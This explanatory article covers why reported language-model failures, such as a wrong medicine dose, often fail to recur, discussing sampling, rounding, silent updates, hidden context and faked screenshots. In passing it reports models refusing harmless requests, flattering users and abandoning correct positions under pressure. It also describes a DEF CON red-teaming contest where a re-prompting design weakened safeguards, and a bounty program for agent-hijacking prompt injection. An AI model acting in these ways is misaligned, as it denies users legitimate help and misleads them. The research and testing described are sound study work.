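# Reproducing reported failures in stochastic and silently updated language models

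## What counts as reproducing a language model's failure?

A language model is a program that generates text by predicting what comes next, and companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini around such models. Users often publish examples of chatbots giving false, harmful or absurd answers. A *reported failure* is an output that someone says a language model produced and that they judge wrong, harmful or otherwise unacceptable. Other people then try to reproduce the failure, or make it happen again, and frequently cannot. One cause is chance, which affects almost every answer. Another is that the reporter and the person checking may have unknowingly used different systems, because providers run many versions and change them often.

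Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how much fever medicine to give a two-year-old, and it gives ten times the safe dose. The parent posts a screenshot, which spreads. Three readers type the same question into the same chatbot, and each gets the correct dose. Some commenters decide the parent forged the screenshot. Others think the company has quietly fixed the fault, or that the parent happened to get a wrong answer from a chatbot that is usually right.

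The three readers have a *failed replication*, which is a set of attempts to match a report that do not produce the reported failure. This result is compatible with every explanation the commenters proposed and with several others that nobody proposed.

Chatbots have also given doses that changed from one attempt to the next in real tests. Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026), in *User Beware*, put three antibiotic-dosing questions about patients with failing kidneys to the free versions of six chatbots between July and September 2025. Six investigators entered identical text and received different doses. Each investigator also put the questions to one chatbot three times, closing the browser in between, and the doses often changed again. In the most extreme case, the highest daily dose was eleven times the lowest. The questions were hard, experts often answer them with a range, and newer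 models have replaced the ones tested, so the figures are a poor guide to how often a current chatbot gets a simple dose wrong. But they show that a user can enter the same prompt into the same chatbot and get materially different medical advice within a short time.

### How a chatbot produces an answer

A language model works with *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In Claude models, a token is about 3.5 characters of English, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. The model computes a probability for each token that could come next in a text. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model assigns these probabilities to the word after "So long and thanks for": 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that". The software then picks a token at random, weighted by these probabilities, which is called *sampling*.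 If it picks "all", that word is added to the text and the model computes probabilities for the next word, now 0.77 for "the" and 0.17 for "your". This repeats until the answer is complete.

An early draw affects everything after it, because the model continues from the words already there. In the invented case, the model may have given most of the probability to the right dose and a little to a figure ten times too large. If the wrong figure comes up in one conversation out of twenty, three readers who each ask the question once will most likely all get the right dose, even if the system hasn't changed. Raising a setting called *temperature* makes sampling more random, and when it is close to zero the model nearly always picks the most likely token. However, Anthropic warns that identical inputs can produce different outputs even at zero.

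The probabilities depend on the *context*, which is everything the model is given before it answers. Besides the user's latest message, which may be a small part of it, the context can include earlier turns of the conversation, stored memories about the user, and web pages retrieved for the question. It usually begins with a *system prompt*, which contains standing instructions that the provider, or a company using the provider's model, places ahead of the user's message and seldom shows to the user. The parent may have mentioned a concentrated form of the medicine ten minutes earlier. In that case, the model was answering a different question from the one in the screenshot, and the three readers tested only the part of the context that the screenshot showed.

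### The system around the model

The readers in the example used a product in which the model is one of several parts, and the other parts can also affect the results. In a hacking contest at the DEF CON conference in August 2024, 495 participants looked for flaws in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, while a second model, WildGuard, screened for harmful requests and responses. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the judges discovered a problem while reviewing the participants' reports. When WildGuard flagged something, the software prompted OLMo again with added instructions to refuse, instead of inserting a fixed refusal. This made the safeguards easier to get around, and participants could not see it. Someone who tested OLMo with the same filter but a fixed refusal could have failed to reproduce a genuine report.

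*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts the changes that providers make after release into three layers. Changes to the model layer alter the trained network. The system layer includes system prompts, safety filters, document retrieval, and *routing*, the automatic choice of which model or server handles a request. The surface layer covers differences between a chat window and an *API*, the interface through which programs send requests to a model.

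An *access route* is the way a request reaches a model, such as a website, a phone app, a social network, the provider's API or another company's host. Two routes can offer a model under the same name and still behave differently. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's Azure service applies a default content filter that OpenAI's own API lacks. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) add in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* that a chat window may have moderation filters and system-prompt rules that are absent from the API, where researchers do most of their testing.

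A model's name does not always identify one fixed version. A *snapshot* is a fixed version with its own identifier, and an *alias* is a name that the provider can point at a newer version. In late 2025 Anthropic listed "claude-opus-4-1" as an alias for the snapshot "claude-opus-4-1-20250805", and told developers that it typically moved aliases within a week of releasing a new snapshot. An undated name is no longer a sure sign of an alias, because identifiers from the Claude 4.6 generation onward refer to a fixed version but carry no date, according to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the alias "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while the system behind it went through ten documented releases.

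Ordinary users see even less. Abraham and Bucknall checked seven providers that run both an API and a chatbot, and none disclosed which snapshot was serving the chatbot. The parent and the three readers could all have seen the same product name while talking to different versions. The provider may also have made a *silent update* between the first question and the last, which is a change that affects behaviour and that the provider does not publicly disclose with a version and a date.

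Reporting forms often lack fields for the details developers need to act on a report. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts, including staff of the large developers. Developers need to know the model, the version, the access channel and the user's location, but most of the forms have a field only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box.

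### Same words, same kind of failure, same failure rate

With an ordinary software bug, the same input on the same version normally gives the same result, so programmers can use a strict test. *AIFaultBench* (2026), a collection of real faults in AI software, fixed the random seeds (the starting values for a program's random numbers) and ran each case three times. It counted a bug as reproduced only if all three runs matched the original report, and for crashes it required exactly the same error message.

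By that standard, the parent's report would fail as soon as the chatbot gave a correct answer. But the standard requires control that people testing a commercial chatbot do not have, since they cannot fix the seed in a chat window or keep the model version from changing. Even an API gives them only partial control. OpenAI supplies a "system fingerprint", a code for the configuration behind a response. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a researcher can use it to detect a change but cannot go back to the earlier configuration.

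The usual scientific terms do not settle the question either. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) uses the definitions of the ACM, a professional body for computing, in which reproducibility requires the same measuring system under the same operating conditions, and replicability requires a different measuring system. Repeating a study on a commercial model that has changed in the meantime fits neither definition. Some disciplines also reverse the two terms. It is more useful to ask what should recur: the same words, the same kind of failure, or the same failure rate.

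Requiring identical wording makes sense when the words themselves do the harm, such as when a model recites somebody's private telephone number. For most reports, it is both too strict and too lax. Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek (2026), in *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, point out that two answers can use different words for the same content, or read almost alike and differ in substance. For example, "Give 5 ml" and "Give 50 ml" differ by one character, but the second dose is ten times larger.

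Their own experiment shows how stable the general content of answers can be. They asked both models 15 questions about bird flu, 30 times each in the original form and 30 times in each of five reworded forms, with the temperature at the usual consumer default of 1.0. A separate program converted every answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and they compared the lists. Average similarity was between 0.93 and 0.97 on a scale that ends at 1. That is high, though two answers with no measured similarity would still have scored 0.5. One wrong figure in an otherwise identical paragraph may also barely change the score for the whole answer, so such high consistency does not make the parent's screenshot implausible.

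A tester looking for the same kind of failure needs a rule for what counts, preferably written down before the first attempt. Hambrick and colleagues had such a rule for comparing the chatbots' doses with the medical literature, regardless of how the answers were phrased. A recommendation was concordant if the dose, the interval and the infusion time all matched, partly concordant if only the total daily dose matched, and discordant if the daily total was different. For the fever medicine, the rule might be that any answer above the maximum safe daily dose for the child's weight is a failure. "Any mistake about dosing" would be too loose, since a harmless rounding error would then confirm the report. Accepting only a tenfold overdose would be too strict, since a ninefold one would not count as a failure.

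Anyone reproducing a failure must also decide how broadly to define it beyond the original prompt. The judges at DEF CON found that many participants submitted single prompts that had produced a bad answer once, which could indicate a systematic problem or just chance in sampling. They eventually paid $50 for an interesting single prompt and $500 for a demonstration of more general failure.

The *failure rate* is the share of attempts, under stated conditions, in which the failure appears. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, argue for a standard of this type. They treat any single run of a model as "one draw" from a distribution, and hold that a replication succeeds when it recovers the same distribution of results. They discuss research in which models label large collections of political texts, so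 the original study can supply a distribution for comparison. A screenshot, by contrast, records one failure out of an unknown number of attempts, so the three readers have no original rate to match, though they can measure a rate themselves.

Some organizations include a rate in their definition of a valid report. When OpenAI (2026) opened a bounty program for safety problems in March, it required that attacks which hijack a user's AI agent through planted text be "reproducible at least 50% of the time". This is a sensible filter for a company that must sort through many reports of deliberate attacks, but it would be a poor one for errors in drug doses. If a model recommended an overdose in one answer out of a hundred, the failure would fall far below the threshold, yet if a million parents asked about the dose, ten thousand of them would read the wrong answer.

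For a report like the parent's, the first step is usually to reproduce the same kind of failure, to find out whether the chatbot gives dangerous doses at all. One clear recurrence under matching conditions is enough to show that it does. The failure rate is needed next, to judge how serious the problem is and whether it is news. McGregor and colleagues raise this issue about two incidents in which lawyers filed court papers citing cases that a chatbot had made up. They note that the harm could be an expected result of a known failure rate or a sign of some deeper fault. A single example, however well documented, can't show which explanation is right.

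If the failure does not come back, the possible reasons lead to different observations. More than one reason can apply to the same report.

| Possible reason for non-recurrence | Observation that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Sampling | Many attempts under unchanged conditions produce the failure now and then |
| Missing context | The failure returns when the tester restores earlier turns, files or instructions |
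| Personalization | The failure appears in the reporter's account and not in a new one |
| Regional difference | The failure appears in one country and not in another, with other conditions equal |
| Access route | The failure appears in the app and not through the API, or the reverse |
| Routing | Failing and correct answers come from different models under one product name |
| Changed system prompt | The instructions differ before and after the failure stopped, while the snapshot stays the same |
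| Moved alias or updated model | An older snapshot still fails, and the current version does not |
| Narrow patch, a repair that stops a known prompt or output but leaves the fault in place | The reported prompt now gets a correct answer, but new prompts that should trigger the same fault still fail |
| General repair | The older snapshot fails on both the reported prompt and new ones, and the current version passes on both |
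| Altered or mistaken report | The original conversation record does not contain the answer in the screenshot |

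## Why can the same prompt get different answers from an unchanged model?

A model whose trained network never changes can still give the parent and the three readers different doses. Most of the variation comes from the random draw that follows each of the model's calculations. A smaller part comes from rounding in the calculations, and this variation remains when a tester switches off the draw.

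### From scores to probabilities

The model first gives every possible next token a score, which can be any positive or negative number. A formula called the *softmax* turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here *z* is a token's score, *T* is the temperature and *e* is about 2.718. The denominator sums over the model's whole vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, so that the probabilities add up to 1.

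Suppose only two tokens have a realistic chance of being chosen, and the model's scores for them differ by 2. At temperature T, the likelier token has probability 1/(1 + e^(−2/T)), which is 0.88 when T is 1. Changing the temperature changes this probability but not the scores. Lowering T to 0.5 has the same effect as doubling the gap between the scores and raises the probability to 0.98. Raising T to 2 has the same effect as halving the gap and lowers the probability to 0.73.

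The same arithmetic applies to the fever medicine. Suppose the model gives the tenfold overdose in one answer out of twenty at temperature 1, and a single choice between two tokens determines whether it does. The failure rate then changes with temperature as follows.

| Temperature | Likelier of two tokens whose scores differ by 2 | Overdose that has a 5% chance at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98% | 0.3% |
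| 1 | 88% | 5% |
| 2 | 73% | 19% |

The last column is only a rough guide, because real errors seldom depend on a single choice. Still, a tester who lowers the temperature to 0.5 to get "cleaner" results would see this overdose about one eighteenth as often as the parent's chatbot produces it.

Other settings can remove a rare failure completely. In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) describe an invented customer-service *agent*, a system in which the model's output triggers actions. Given a refund request at temperature 1, the agent has a 0.64 probability of looking up the order, 0.20 of passing the case to a human, 0.14 of asking a question and 0.02 of denying the request. Developers can often set the software to discard unlikely tokens before the draw. One method, *top-p* sampling, keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*. With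 *p* at 0.95, the software keeps only the first three actions, which total 0.98, so the agent will never deny the refund at this step, however often a tester runs it.

### How one token changes a whole answer

Suppose the parent did not say which product was in the cupboard, and the model is about to name one. If it samples "drops", the rest of the answer will probably use the concentration of infant drops. If it samples "syrup", it will calculate a different volume. Both answers may be internally consistent, but one of them is wrong for the parent's bottle.

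The longer the answer, the more likely two runs are to diverge. If two runs have a 99% chance of choosing the same token at each step, they have a 37% chance of still matching after 100 tokens and about a 1 in 23,000 chance after 1,000. Many current models also write long reasoning before the visible answer, and users often see little or none of it. Two runs that give short answers with different doses may therefore have diverged thousands of tokens earlier.

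Different wording often leaves the content of an answer unchanged, but when a model runs as an agent, small differences in its output lead to different actions. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a database query that selects customers whose status is "active" in one run, and "active" or "pending" in another. The wording of the two queries is nearly the same, but they return different customers. The result then enters the context for the agent's next decision, so the runs differ more with every step. An agent may also read web pages, files or records that have changed since the first run, in which case the tester is no longer repeating the same experiment, even if the model and the user's request are the same.

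### Why temperature 0 is not fully repeatable

The softmax formula would divide by zero at temperature 0, so software usually skips the random draw and takes the token with the highest score, a method called *greedy decoding*. The network's calculation contains no deliberate randomness either. Some training methods switch off parts of a network at random, but standard software disables them when the model answers users. The same prompt should therefore get the same answer every time, but on a shared server it often gets different ones.

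*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, explains why, starting with rounding. Computers store the numbers inside a model with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of addition. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then loses the second 4 in the same way. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then rounds 1,008 to 1,010. When He's team added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders, they got 102 different totals.

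The order of addition depends on how many requests the server is handling. To use its processors efficiently, a provider groups requests from different users into a *batch* and runs them through the model together. Each request involves very long sums. In a large batch, each processor core can compute whole sums, but a small batch would leave some cores idle, so the software may split one sum among several cores and then add the partial totals. Splitting the sum groups the same numbers differently, which changes the rounding.

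The size of the batch depends on how busy the service is, which a user can neither see nor control. The same question may therefore go through a slightly different calculation at a busy time than at a quiet one, although the contents of other people's messages do not leak into the answer.

These differences are usually too small to matter. They change a greedy answer only when the top two tokens' scores are so close that a tiny shift reverses their order. After that, the two runs have different contexts and can diverge further.

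Thinking Machines Lab points out that the calculation a model performs to produce an answer normally doesn't depend on the timing of parallel threads, although many engineers blame that timing for differing answers. Some operations on a graphics processor do depend on it, because they add partial results in whatever order the cores finish, and that order varies from run to run. But when the lab multiplied the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times on a graphics processor, it got exactly the same result each time. The results for a single row did change when the lab multiplied it as part of a batch of 2,048 rows instead of on its own.

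A tester who runs an open model on private hardware can reproduce a failure exactly by holding the batches, the software and the processor constant. This would be impossible if unpredictable timing caused the variation. Users of a commercial service cannot control these three conditions, and changing the type of chip would not help them, because servers built on other processors also handle requests in batches.

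### The experiment with 1,000 identical requests

Horace He and colleagues tested the explanation on Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba. They sent it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and let each answer run to 1,000 tokens. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to a sentence about where the physicist was born. They diverged at token 103, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City", both of which are true. Later splits produced the rest of the 80 versions.

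The researchers then replaced the routines that perform the additions with *batch-invariant* ones, which add the numbers for each request in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 answers were identical. The model, the prompt and the temperature had not changed, so this is strong evidence that batching caused the variation in their setup.

Repeatability made the system slower. In a separate test with a smaller model on one processor, the standard software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and a version with an improved routine took 42. The researchers had put little effort into speed, so the remaining gap of about 60% could shrink. The slowdown helps explain why a provider with millions of users might not make repeatability the default.

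Rounding also has some effect above temperature 0. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the probabilities of individual tokens on several kinds of processor and at several batch sizes. The variation was significant for tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8, and negligible for those close to 0 or 1. If a wrong dose has a 5% chance of appearing, rounding will leave that chance almost unchanged, so it is a poor explanation for an overdose that appears only occasionally.

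A test at temperature 0 can therefore miss such a failure. A token with a 5% chance is far less likely than the top token, so greedy decoding will not choose it unless the output has already diverged at an earlier token and changed the context.

### How much do the conclusions vary?

The Feynman experiment counted any difference in wording, which is weak evidence that the answers disagreed. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) measured changes in the final answer. Akimitsu wrote 60 graduate-level economics problems, each with one correct answer, and prepared four versions of each. Thirty-eight models answered each version five times, in separate requests at temperature 0.

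The consistency score was 1 if a model gave the same final answer all five times, and lost 0.2 each time the answer changed. The average score was between 0.86 and 0.88, depending on the version, which means an average of 0.6 to 0.7 changes per set of five answers. In a pilot run, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 changed its final answer in about one case in five. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which has no long reasoning stage, did so less often, though it was not fully consistent.

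Not all of this variation comes from an unchanged model on a single server. Akimitsu reached the models through OpenRouter, a gateway that distributes requests among several companies hosting the same model, and some of the models did not apply the requested temperature. The problems were also hard, and the models got nearly half of the answers wrong. The scores therefore show what an outside tester will see in practice better than they show the size of the rounding effect. One answer at "temperature 0" is still only a sample of the answers the system might give that tester.

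### Temperature settings that have no effect

A tester who asks for temperature 0 may not get it. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) found that 33 of the 205 models in its catalogue offer no control over temperature. Of these, 27 are OpenAI reasoning models that reject the setting, five are recent Anthropic models that either reject or silently ignore it, and one is a Google model that accepts but ignores it.

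A tester who gets an error message at least knows that the setting is unavailable. Kimi K3 runs only at temperature 1.0, and a request for any other value fails. Setting the temperature can also cause an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026).

A setting that fails silently is more troublesome. DeepSeek's developer guide, *Thinking Mode*, explains that its models accept a temperature setting in thinking mode so that older software keeps working, but the setting has no effect. Thinking mode is on by default, so a developer who sends an ordinary request at temperature 0 gets an answer sampled in DeepSeek's usual way, with no warning. Akimitsu sent DeepSeek R1 the same problem twice at temperature 0. Both answers were correct, but the written derivations differed, and one chain of reasoning was about 13% longer.

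The access route can also hide an error. OpenAI's own API rejects temperature settings for GPT-5.5, but when Akimitsu requested a temperature of 1.5 for that model through OpenRouter, the gateway reported success and returned a normal answer. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* also says that temperature settings for Claude 5 Sonnet "will be ignored". A bug report that lists "temperature 0" may therefore describe a setting that the tester requested but the system didn't apply.

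Repeating an open-ended prompt a few times is a rough check of whether the temperature is really 0. At 0, answers tend to share a long opening, as the Feynman answers did for 102 tokens. If they diverge within the first few words, the temperature is probably not actually 0.

Even where the temperature setting works, choosing a low value can affect a test's results. Google recommends temperature 1.0 for its Gemini 3 models and warns that lower values may make them worse at complex tasks. *Performance and failure modes of AI chatbots on a novel concept inventory* (2026) tested two of these models on physics questions at 0.7, then repeated the work at 1.0, asking each question 30 times. Three questions that the study had singled out as difficult remained as hard as before. Still, a tester who finds a failure only at a temperature the public product never uses has not reproduced what the public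 experienced.

### What a seed does and does not fix

The random draws in a language model come from a formula whose output only looks random, so the same seed always gives the same sequence of numbers.

The software chooses each token using the next number in the sequence, which lies between 0 and 1. Each possible token occupies a stretch of that range whose length equals its probability. In the fever-medicine example, the correct dose might occupy 0 to 0.95 and the overdose the rest. A seed that yields 0.97 at this step will produce the overdose on every run, as long as the probabilities stay the same. Hydari and Iqbal provide a script that demonstrates this with two copies of GPT-2, a small older model, on an ordinary processor. The copies should generate identical text if they use matching software and the same seed, even though both are sampling.

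On a shared server, the boundaries between tokens can move slightly. If rounding shifts the boundary from 0.95 to 0.9501, a draw of 0.97 still gives the overdose, but a draw of 0.95005 now gives the correct dose. Few draws fall that close to a boundary, so fixing the seed should prevent most differences but not all. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) found this pattern in thousands of fixed-seed answers from OpenAI's API, where differences were rare and clustered at a small number of token positions.

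Providers do not promise identical answers, even when the developer sets a seed. When OpenAI (2023) introduced its seed setting, it told developers that outputs would "mostly be identical" if the seed, the other settings and the system fingerprint all matched. Google Cloud describes its seed as a best effort and uses a random one unless the developer sets it. Microsoft warns that even with a seed, answers are generally less repeatable when the request sets a higher length limit, which is consistent with small differences accumulating in long texts.

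Seeds are also becoming harder to use. A user on OpenAI's developer forum says the company now marks the seed setting as deprecated in its main chat interface (*Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*). *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* counted 25 models that accept no seed, in addition to the 33 without temperature control.

A seed controls only the random draws used in sampling. It cannot restore a missing part of the context, keep a retrieved web page from changing, or bring back an earlier version of the model.

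Where a seed is available, a tester can fix it to find out whether a change to the prompt caused a change in the answer. Measuring a failure rate requires a new random draw for each attempt, because a hundred runs with the same seed will mostly repeat one draw, and a hundred correct answers would then be little better evidence than one. The number of attempts needed depends on how rare the failure is.

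### Would repeatable answers solve the problem?

Making models deterministic, so that the same input always gives the same output, would help people check disputed screenshots. If the parent could supply the complete input and the exact version of the model, anyone could run it and see whether it produced the overdose. Determinism would also make faults easier to trace. Hydari and Iqbal recommend deterministic or seeded runs for this purpose, because a developer can change one part of the system and attribute any new behaviour to that change.

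But a repeatable answer only shows what the model does with one exact prompt, and parents word their questions differently. Suppose the correct dose scores 2 points higher than the overdose under the original wording. At temperature 0 the model gives the correct dose every time, so even a thousand repetitions would not reveal the risk of an overdose. Then another parent mentions the child's age in a different place, the overdose scores 0.1 higher, and the model gives the overdose every time. Sampling at temperature 1 would have produced the overdose in 52% of answers to the new wording, but also in 12% of answers to the original, which would have warned a tester who tried only the first prompt.

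Akimitsu's experiment shows that real models can combine steady answers with this kind of sensitivity. Two of the four versions of each problem contained an irrelevant passage, typically 37 words long, which did not change the correct answer. The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse. But the average consistency score barely changed, meaning that the models repeated their answers about as reliably as before. The five models with no reasoning mode became slightly more consistent when the passage was present, though five is too few to generalize from.

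*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) goes further and argues against deterministic inference in general. That is too sweeping for someone investigating a reported failure, because a deterministic replay can show whether a particular input produced a particular answer, which sampling leaves open. Repeated sampling across several wordings is still needed to estimate how many other parents would receive the same bad advice.

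## Does the shared example show everything the model was given?

Sampling and rounding explain different answers only when everyone gives the model the same input. The three readers copied the question from the parent's screenshot, but the model may have received much more than that.

### What a screenshot can leave out

A screenshot can leave out instructions as well as facts from earlier turns, such as the parent's mention of a concentrated product. The user may have told the model to play a careless doctor, or to answer every question with one number and no warnings. If the screenshot shows only the last exchange, the answer looks like a spontaneous error even though the user asked for something like it.

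Other input never appears in the conversation window. ChatGPT users can write *custom instructions*, which are standing requests about how the chatbot should answer. They can also group chats into a project with its own instructions, files and linked folders. Project instructions override the general ones, according to OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT*, so a user who reports a failure and shares their custom instructions may be sharing the wrong set. OpenAI says elsewhere that changes to custom instructions affect only future conversations, so an old chat may have run under instructions that the user has since deleted. A screenshot also omits stored memories and the provider's system prompt.

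A chatbot that searches the web adds the pages it finds to the context. The screenshot may show links to them, but not the passages the model read. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found that splitting a question over several turns changed what the search software retrieved, even when the turns together meant the same as the original question. A tester who retypes only the last message may therefore give the model different sources as well as a shorter conversation.

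### Complete, cropped and fabricated examples

A complete example contains everything the model received. A cropped one shows a real answer without some of the context the model received, and a fabricated one shows an answer that no model produced. Almost every genuine screenshot is cropped, because users rarely see the system prompt.

Google's AI Overviews are summaries of search results written by a language model. In May 2024, soon after they became available to all users in the United States, real and fabricated examples of them spread together. In *AI Overviews*, a post about the episode, Google admitted that some absurd answers were real, including advice to use glue to make cheese stick to pizza. It also said that a very large number of screenshots were fake, and that dangerous answers about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression had never appeared. Quartz's list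 of viral cases included a suggestion that a depressed user jump off the Golden Gate Bridge, and the same article quoted Google's denial.

Google encouraged people who saw such screenshots to run the search themselves. If the bad answer appears, that confirms the report. If it does not, the screenshot may have been fake, or Google may have fixed the problem, since it announced more than a dozen technical changes to AI Overviews in the same post. Google's internal records could show which, but outsiders cannot inspect them.

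Anyone can fake a screenshot without image-editing skills. They can change the text of a web page in their browser and then take the screenshot. Other forms of evidence are harder to fake, but each leaves something out.

| Evidence | Advantage over a screenshot | What it can still omit |
|---|---|---|
| Shared link | The provider's own site displays the conversation | Earlier turns, if the user shared a single reply; custom instructions, memories and the system prompt |
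| Data export | It can contain whole conversations that the user never shared | The system prompt; anything the user removed from the file after downloading it |
| Screen recording | It can show the full conversation, and reloading the page undoes edits made in the browser | Settings the user never opened; the text of retrieved pages; the system prompt |

Viewers should check that a shared link leads to the provider's real domain. According to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a link from a personal ChatGPT account shows the conversation as it stood when the user created or last updated the link. Two people may therefore see different amounts of the conversation if the user updates the link between their visits. The export lists each shared link's identifier beside its conversation's identifier, so a tester can match the two.

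In November 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini told a graduate student in Michigan to die. CBS News reported the incident, and *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites it among cases of harm linked to chatbots. A public link let other people read the whole conversation, and the earlier turns were homework questions about the problems of older adults. The link made forgery very unlikely and showed that the student had not typed a request for abuse earlier in the conversation, but it could not rule out instructions stored elsewhere.

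### How much does the wording matter?

Someone who retypes a prompt from an image can easily lose a line break or correct a spelling mistake. Such details sometimes mattered a great deal for older models. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) tested ten prompt formats on each of 53 tasks, changing only formatting such as the capitals in a label or the punctuation after it. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, with LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points.

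More recent models are still sensitive to small changes. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered multiple-choice questions without changing the correct answers. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy two commercial models lost under the most harmful change of each type, averaged over six tests.

| Change to the prompt | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
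| Typos, missing small words, odd spacing | 6.5 | 9.3 |
| Quotation marks, spaces or blank lines around the prompt | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Added text, such as a persona or an emotional phrase | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Paraphrase | 0.4 | 5.7 |

These figures probably overstate the effect of wording. Romanou and colleagues ran each condition once, so some of the differences come from chance, and taking the worst result of each type favors runs that happened to go badly. They also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning.

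Part of the prompt sensitivity reported in earlier studies came from the scoring. Many tests count a correct answer as an error if it isn't in the expected form. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on the same questions with 12 prompt templates. Under traditional scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on one science test ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a second language model judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one, the standard deviation fell to half a point. Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of evaluation.

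Their own data show that a stable average does not settle the matter for a single reported prompt. Human annotators checked answers to 50 questions from each of six tests. Only 73% of the questions were marked right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12, and on a test of graduate-level science the figure was 52%. Average accuracy can stay level while individual answers flip, as long as about as many flip to right as to wrong. The models used greedy decoding, so ordinary sampling does not explain the flips. The three readers care about one question, and a small change in its wording could reverse the result even if the model's average is stable.

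Some failures survive rewording. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 answered that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) used automated searches to find prompts that trigger such misplaced behaviour, including contradicting a true statement or refusing a harmless request. They took the 45 strongest prompts from each search, reworded each in 20 ways and sampled 100 answers to every version. In most of the experiments, the model still failed tens of percent of the time, only slightly less often than with the original wording. However, the searches favoured prompts that failed badly, so an error that a user meets by chance may be less likely to survive rewording.

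Order and language matter too. Romanou and colleagues point to earlier studies in which rearranging the options in a multiple-choice question changed models' accuracy. They did not test translation, so their figures don't measure its effect. One of the exchanges that Murray and colleagues print, about whether to pay for cancer treatment, is an English translation from Dutch. Pasting the English version into a chatbot would test a different prompt, so a tester should ask for the original text first.

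### Why do long conversations fail more often?

A user who gives information bit by bit often gets a worse answer than one who gives it all at once. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting complete instructions into pieces. In one task, the model must work out how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, a simulated user first asks how long it will take the boy to be ready, then adds at most one fact per message.

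The researchers tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming and arithmetic, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Average performance was 39% lower when the instructions arrived in pieces. They ran each conversation ten times, and the gap between good and bad runs (the 90th and 10th percentiles) more than doubled, to about 50 points on a scale of 100. In a smaller experiment with two models, dividing the instructions into two parts was enough to cause the problem.

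The models tended to answer too early, guess the missing details and then rely on their own wrong answers. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 with the complete instruction and 59.1 with the divided one. Adding a final message that restated all the facts raised the lower score to 76.6. Even at temperature 0, good and bad runs still differed by around 30 points.

Collecting the facts from a reporter's long conversation into one prompt gives the model an easier task than the conversation did, so a correct answer is not evidence against the report. When Laban and colleagues combined the pieces of a conversation into a single message, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance.

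Newer models have the same weakness to varying degrees. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026), simulated users also corrected earlier details and switched tasks. After six such changes, GPT-5.5's accuracy on arithmetic problems fell from 99.0% to 80.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on a software engineering test fell only from 86% to 84%.

*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) reports that GPT-5's average score on real patients' questions fell from 75.2 out of 100 on the opening question to 59.0 on the first follow-up. The follow-up questions may have been harder, so the length of the conversation may not explain the whole drop.

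Some failures can appear only after the first reply, because they are reactions to a user who keeps pressing. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user push chatbots toward flattery or agreement with false claims over five messages. One failure they score is abandoning a well-supported position when the user insists but offers no new evidence. A tester who sends only one message cannot see this failure, because the model has to state the position before it can abandon it.

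### The bromide poisoning case

Missing context can also mislead when a test appears to succeed. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to hospital saying that his neighbour was poisoning him, and who soon began to hallucinate. For three months he had replaced table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide bought online. Bromide builds up in the body and can cause psychosis, and the level in his blood was more than 200 times the upper limit of normal. He said he had read in ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride.

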